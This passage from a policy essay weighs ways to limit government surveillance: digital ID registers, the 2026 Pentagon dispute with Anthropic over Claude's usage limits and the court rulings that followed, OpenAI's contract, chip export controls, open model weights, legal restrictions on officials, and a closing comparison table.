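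It would mostly hurt poor people. Someone with no proof of identity may be unable to open a bank account or draw a pension. In *New framework argues government AI depends on strong DPI*, Liang (2026) reports the opposite view from the leverage argument. The Centre for Digital Public Infrastructure says governments need trusted digital public infrastructure (DPI) before AI can work across public services. This makes sense, because a model that decides who gets a disability payment is useless if it can't match medical records to applicants.

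But digital ID also shuts people out. EFF cites a finding by the campaign group Big Brother Watch that only about 20% of applicants for Britain's main welfare benefit can use online identity checks. It also describes how people lost jobs or became homeless because of failures in Britain's online visa system. An AI system for disability payments needs reliable records within one field of government, but the number in the clinic's file doesn't have to match the one held by the phone company. Sector-specific numbers like Austria's would therefore serve it nearly as well as a single shared number.

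### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The most public attempt to limit surveillance by restricting AI models was in the United States in 2026. Anthropic's contract with the Defense Department (now calling itself the Department of War) prohibited using its model Claude for lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In January the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts.

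Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the dates below from a court opinion. On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept the new terms. It refused on the 26th. Amodei wrote that day that mass surveillance was legal only insofar as the law had not caught up with AI. He noted that the Pentagon had threatened both to label Anthropic a security risk and to force its cooperation under a law for essential supplies, and called the threats contradictory. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a "supply chain risk", and the department then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

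OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes a contract that allows "all lawful purposes" but says the company can enforce its own ban on mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon can use OpenAI's models only through the cloud, with safety software that OpenAI runs, and OpenAI employees with security clearances stay involved. OpenAI argues that a later change in surveillance law would not loosen the terms, because the contract refers to the law as it stands today.

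Critics objected that the original wording let the Pentagon analyse data it had bought. On 2 March OpenAI and the Pentagon added a clause that bars the department from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans and mentions commercially acquired data. The department also said that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

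Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal with the Department of Defense* argues that the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" could greatly weaken the new clause, and EFF notes that agencies often rely on data they collected incidentally or bought. If an analyst asks the model to find foreign agents in a purchased file that happens to contain the movements of 50 million Americans, he is not deliberately tracking those Americans, so the clause may not apply, even though the model has processed all their journeys. The clause also binds only the Defense Department, so it does not cover the immigration agencies, which belong to Homeland Security.

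DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026) reports that on 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle for "lawful operational use" on its classified networks. The technology site The Next Web concluded that any company that limits military use will lose its place to one that does not.

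Anthropic sued under the two laws Hegseth had used, and the results so far conflict. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that she also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order barring military contractors from dealing with it. But on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

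The majority's reasoning makes it risky for a company to build limits into its product, because it means a developer who trains a model to refuse mass surveillance has given the government grounds to exclude it. The law covers the danger that someone might manipulate a product to deny its function, and the judges held that a company's motive is irrelevant. Anthropic said it had no remote "kill switch", but the court answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't be expected to keep using an old one.

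Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law was aimed at sabotage and deception, not at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling would expose American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major pro-executive panel rulings since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

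None of this shows that the Pentagon carried out mass surveillance of Americans, which OpenAI says the department considers illegal and had no plans to do. But the dispute tests whether one company's refusal can restrain a government, and about nine weeks after Anthropic refused, the Pentagon had signed eight other suppliers. A law that bound every supplier would be a stronger limit on models. The EU's AI Act bans some surveillance uses regardless of who supplies the system, but it exempts military and national security uses, so it would not cover a contract like this one.

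The dispute was also about data, because Amodei's example of mass surveillance relied on records that the government buys. Peluso, otherwise unsympathetic to Amodei, concluded that the most effective prevention is to keep such records off the market. This conclusion applies the leverage argument to data brokers instead of registers.

### Chips and open weights

Governments can also limit models by restricting the hardware that runs them. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Amodei supports such controls and says Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

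Surveillance needs too little hardware for limits on processors to stop it. On the assumptions used earlier, transcribing every phone call in a country of 40 million would take about 1,400 processors. Reading the resulting 30 billion words a day, or about 350,000 a second, would take 35 more if each can handle 10,000 words a second. All of these processors would fit in about 180 servers. Companies train the largest models on more than 100,000 processors, so a control strict enough to prevent that training could still leave a police ministry with enough processors to monitor every call.

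Controls on particular surveillance companies have not stopped them either. In October 2019 the US government put the camera maker Hikvision, the face recognition company SenseTime and others on a trade blacklist over their role in Xinjiang. Hikvision's revenue was about 50% higher in 2023 than in 2019, since most of its customers are in China.

Chip controls may matter more for other routes to lock-in. Giving each of 40 million people a separate AI watcher would take 40 million processors, even if one per person were enough, and replacing soldiers and officials with machines would also take enormous numbers. Limits on hardware are also among the few measures that outsiders can apply to an existing dictatorship. In *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Mei (2026) finds that the Chinese Communist Party increasingly relies on AI for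 internal security, though this may create new vulnerabilities. Campaigners in Europe or America cannot shrink China's population register, but their governments can decide which chips to sell to China.

Many models are beyond any control because their weights have been published, and a police force can run a downloaded copy on its own servers. Open models did well at identifying interviewees in the *AgentDoxx* tests, so a rule against publishing more powerful ones would come too late to prevent that use. It might still keep more dangerous abilities from some governments for a while. According to the German broadcaster DW, Reflection, one of the Pentagon's new suppliers, makes open models. If the Pentagon runs them on its own machines, Reflection would have none of the oversight that OpenAI says it has.

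### Limits on how officials use the records

Besides limiting registers or models, governments can restrict what officials do with records they already hold. A ban on combining databases addresses the step that remains in most countries. The United States has had a weak ban since the Privacy Act of 1974, which stops agencies from sharing personal records without consent but lets them do so for any "routine use" they have announced. This gives very little protection, because agencies write the exception themselves. In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to open their unclassified records to one another in order to find waste and fraud, and the citizenship database followed three months later. A ban would work better if the files also lacked a common number, because an official who ignored it would then have to infer which records belonged to the same person, which produces errors.

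Requiring a warrant for purchased data would close the gap that Amodei described. In a brief filed in Anthropic's case with their *Unopposed Motion for Leave to File Brief as Amici Curiae* (2026), the ACLU and CDT argued that US statutes do not stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court order to get, that intelligence agencies interpret constitutional protections narrowly, and that the existing rules are hard to enforce. A warrant rule binds only officials who obey it, whereas a ban on selling the data would leave less for a later government that ignores the law to take. Peluso stops short of a ban because he thinks governments have legitimate uses for such data, and he wants Congress to decide what should be for sale.

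Live face recognition is easier to define, because police compare the faces of passers-by with a watch list. A sensible limit would exempt verification. The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* mentions US agencies that tested comparing a person's photo ID with a live image before letting them into a government website, which identifies only people who have asked to be identified. The campaign group Privacy International, by contrast, lists protests first among its examples of authoritarian face recognition in *The ‘Authoritarian Use of Technology’* (2026).

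British courts have already tried to limit police use of face recognition. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had used live face recognition unlawfully, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where. The force rewrote its policy and carried on, and 13 British forces now use face recognition vans, according to Bernard. Legislatures can also reverse direction, as Hungary's did in March 2025 when it restricted Pride marches and let police use face recognition to identify people who attended banned assemblies. This change needed only a vote because the cameras were already in place.

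*RAND warns security biometrics, digital ID can become tools for targeting* (Kimery, 2026) reports RAND's recommendation that security agencies should have to justify their need for biometric, digital identity and AI systems before acquiring them. The main advantage is that, before a purchase, no agency depends on the system and no contractor has staff to lay off. Amsterdam, by contrast, had to build and test SlimmeCheck before abandoning it. The proposal also covers both registers and models, so there is no need to choose between them. Its weakness is that it depends on someone having the power to refuse, and an agency that judges its own justification will usually accept it. Homeland Security had still not published a policy on Mobile Fortify after agents had used it tens of thousands of times.

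Most of these rules depend on the government obeying judges. Courts stopped the registers in Jamaica and Mexico and annulled the EU's retention law, but Russia left the European Court of Human Rights' system. Judges also disagree, as the two Anthropic rulings show, and an appeals court tends to be cautious when a defense secretary invokes national security.

### The options compared

The table compares the options by how soon each could take effect, whether outsiders would notice a breach, how a later government could undo the option, and what it would do to a government that is already hostile. The entries are rough judgements based on the cases above.

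| Option | Speed | Visibility of a breach | How a later government undoes it | Effect on a hostile government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse or delete a register | Years to win politically, weeks to delete | High, since people have to enrol | Enrols everyone again, in months or a few years | Delays it, if done before it takes over |
| Unlinkable identity designs | Years | Low without access to code and keys | Uses any keys that remain, or changes the software | May protect past records, but not future ones |
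| Ban on combining databases | Months | Low without auditors or leaks | Writes an exception | Almost none if the files share a number |
| Warrants for purchased data | Months | Low, though contracts sometimes leak | Repeals or reinterprets the rule | None |
| Ban on selling location data | A year or more | Medium, because brokers need to find customers | Lets the trade resume and waits for new data | Leaves it fewer old records |
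| Limits on live face recognition | Months | Medium, since the same cameras can do either job | Changes a setting | None |
| Justification before purchase | From the next purchase | High if agencies must publish | Waives the requirement | Leaves it fewer systems to inherit |
| A company's limits on its own model | Immediate | High to the company, if it runs the model | Changes supplier | Little while other models are available |
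| Export controls on chips | Months to years | Medium, because smugglers hide shipments | Lifts them | Little for tracking, more for replacing soldiers and officials |
| Keeping new model weights private | Immediate | High, since publication is public | Allows one release, which nobody can recall | Little for tracking |
| Independent courts | Decades to build | High | Replaces or ignores the judges | Slows it until it stops obeying |

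A hostile government can cancel a rule as soon as it takes office, so after that it is constrained mostly by what it lacks. It might lack fingerprints that nobody collected, location histories that brokers never kept, or chips that foreign companies never delivered. It can acquire each of these with enough time. Fingerprints are probably the quickest to collect, provided people come when summoned. Location histories take as long to accumulate as the period they cover, and a government can't go back and collect last year's.
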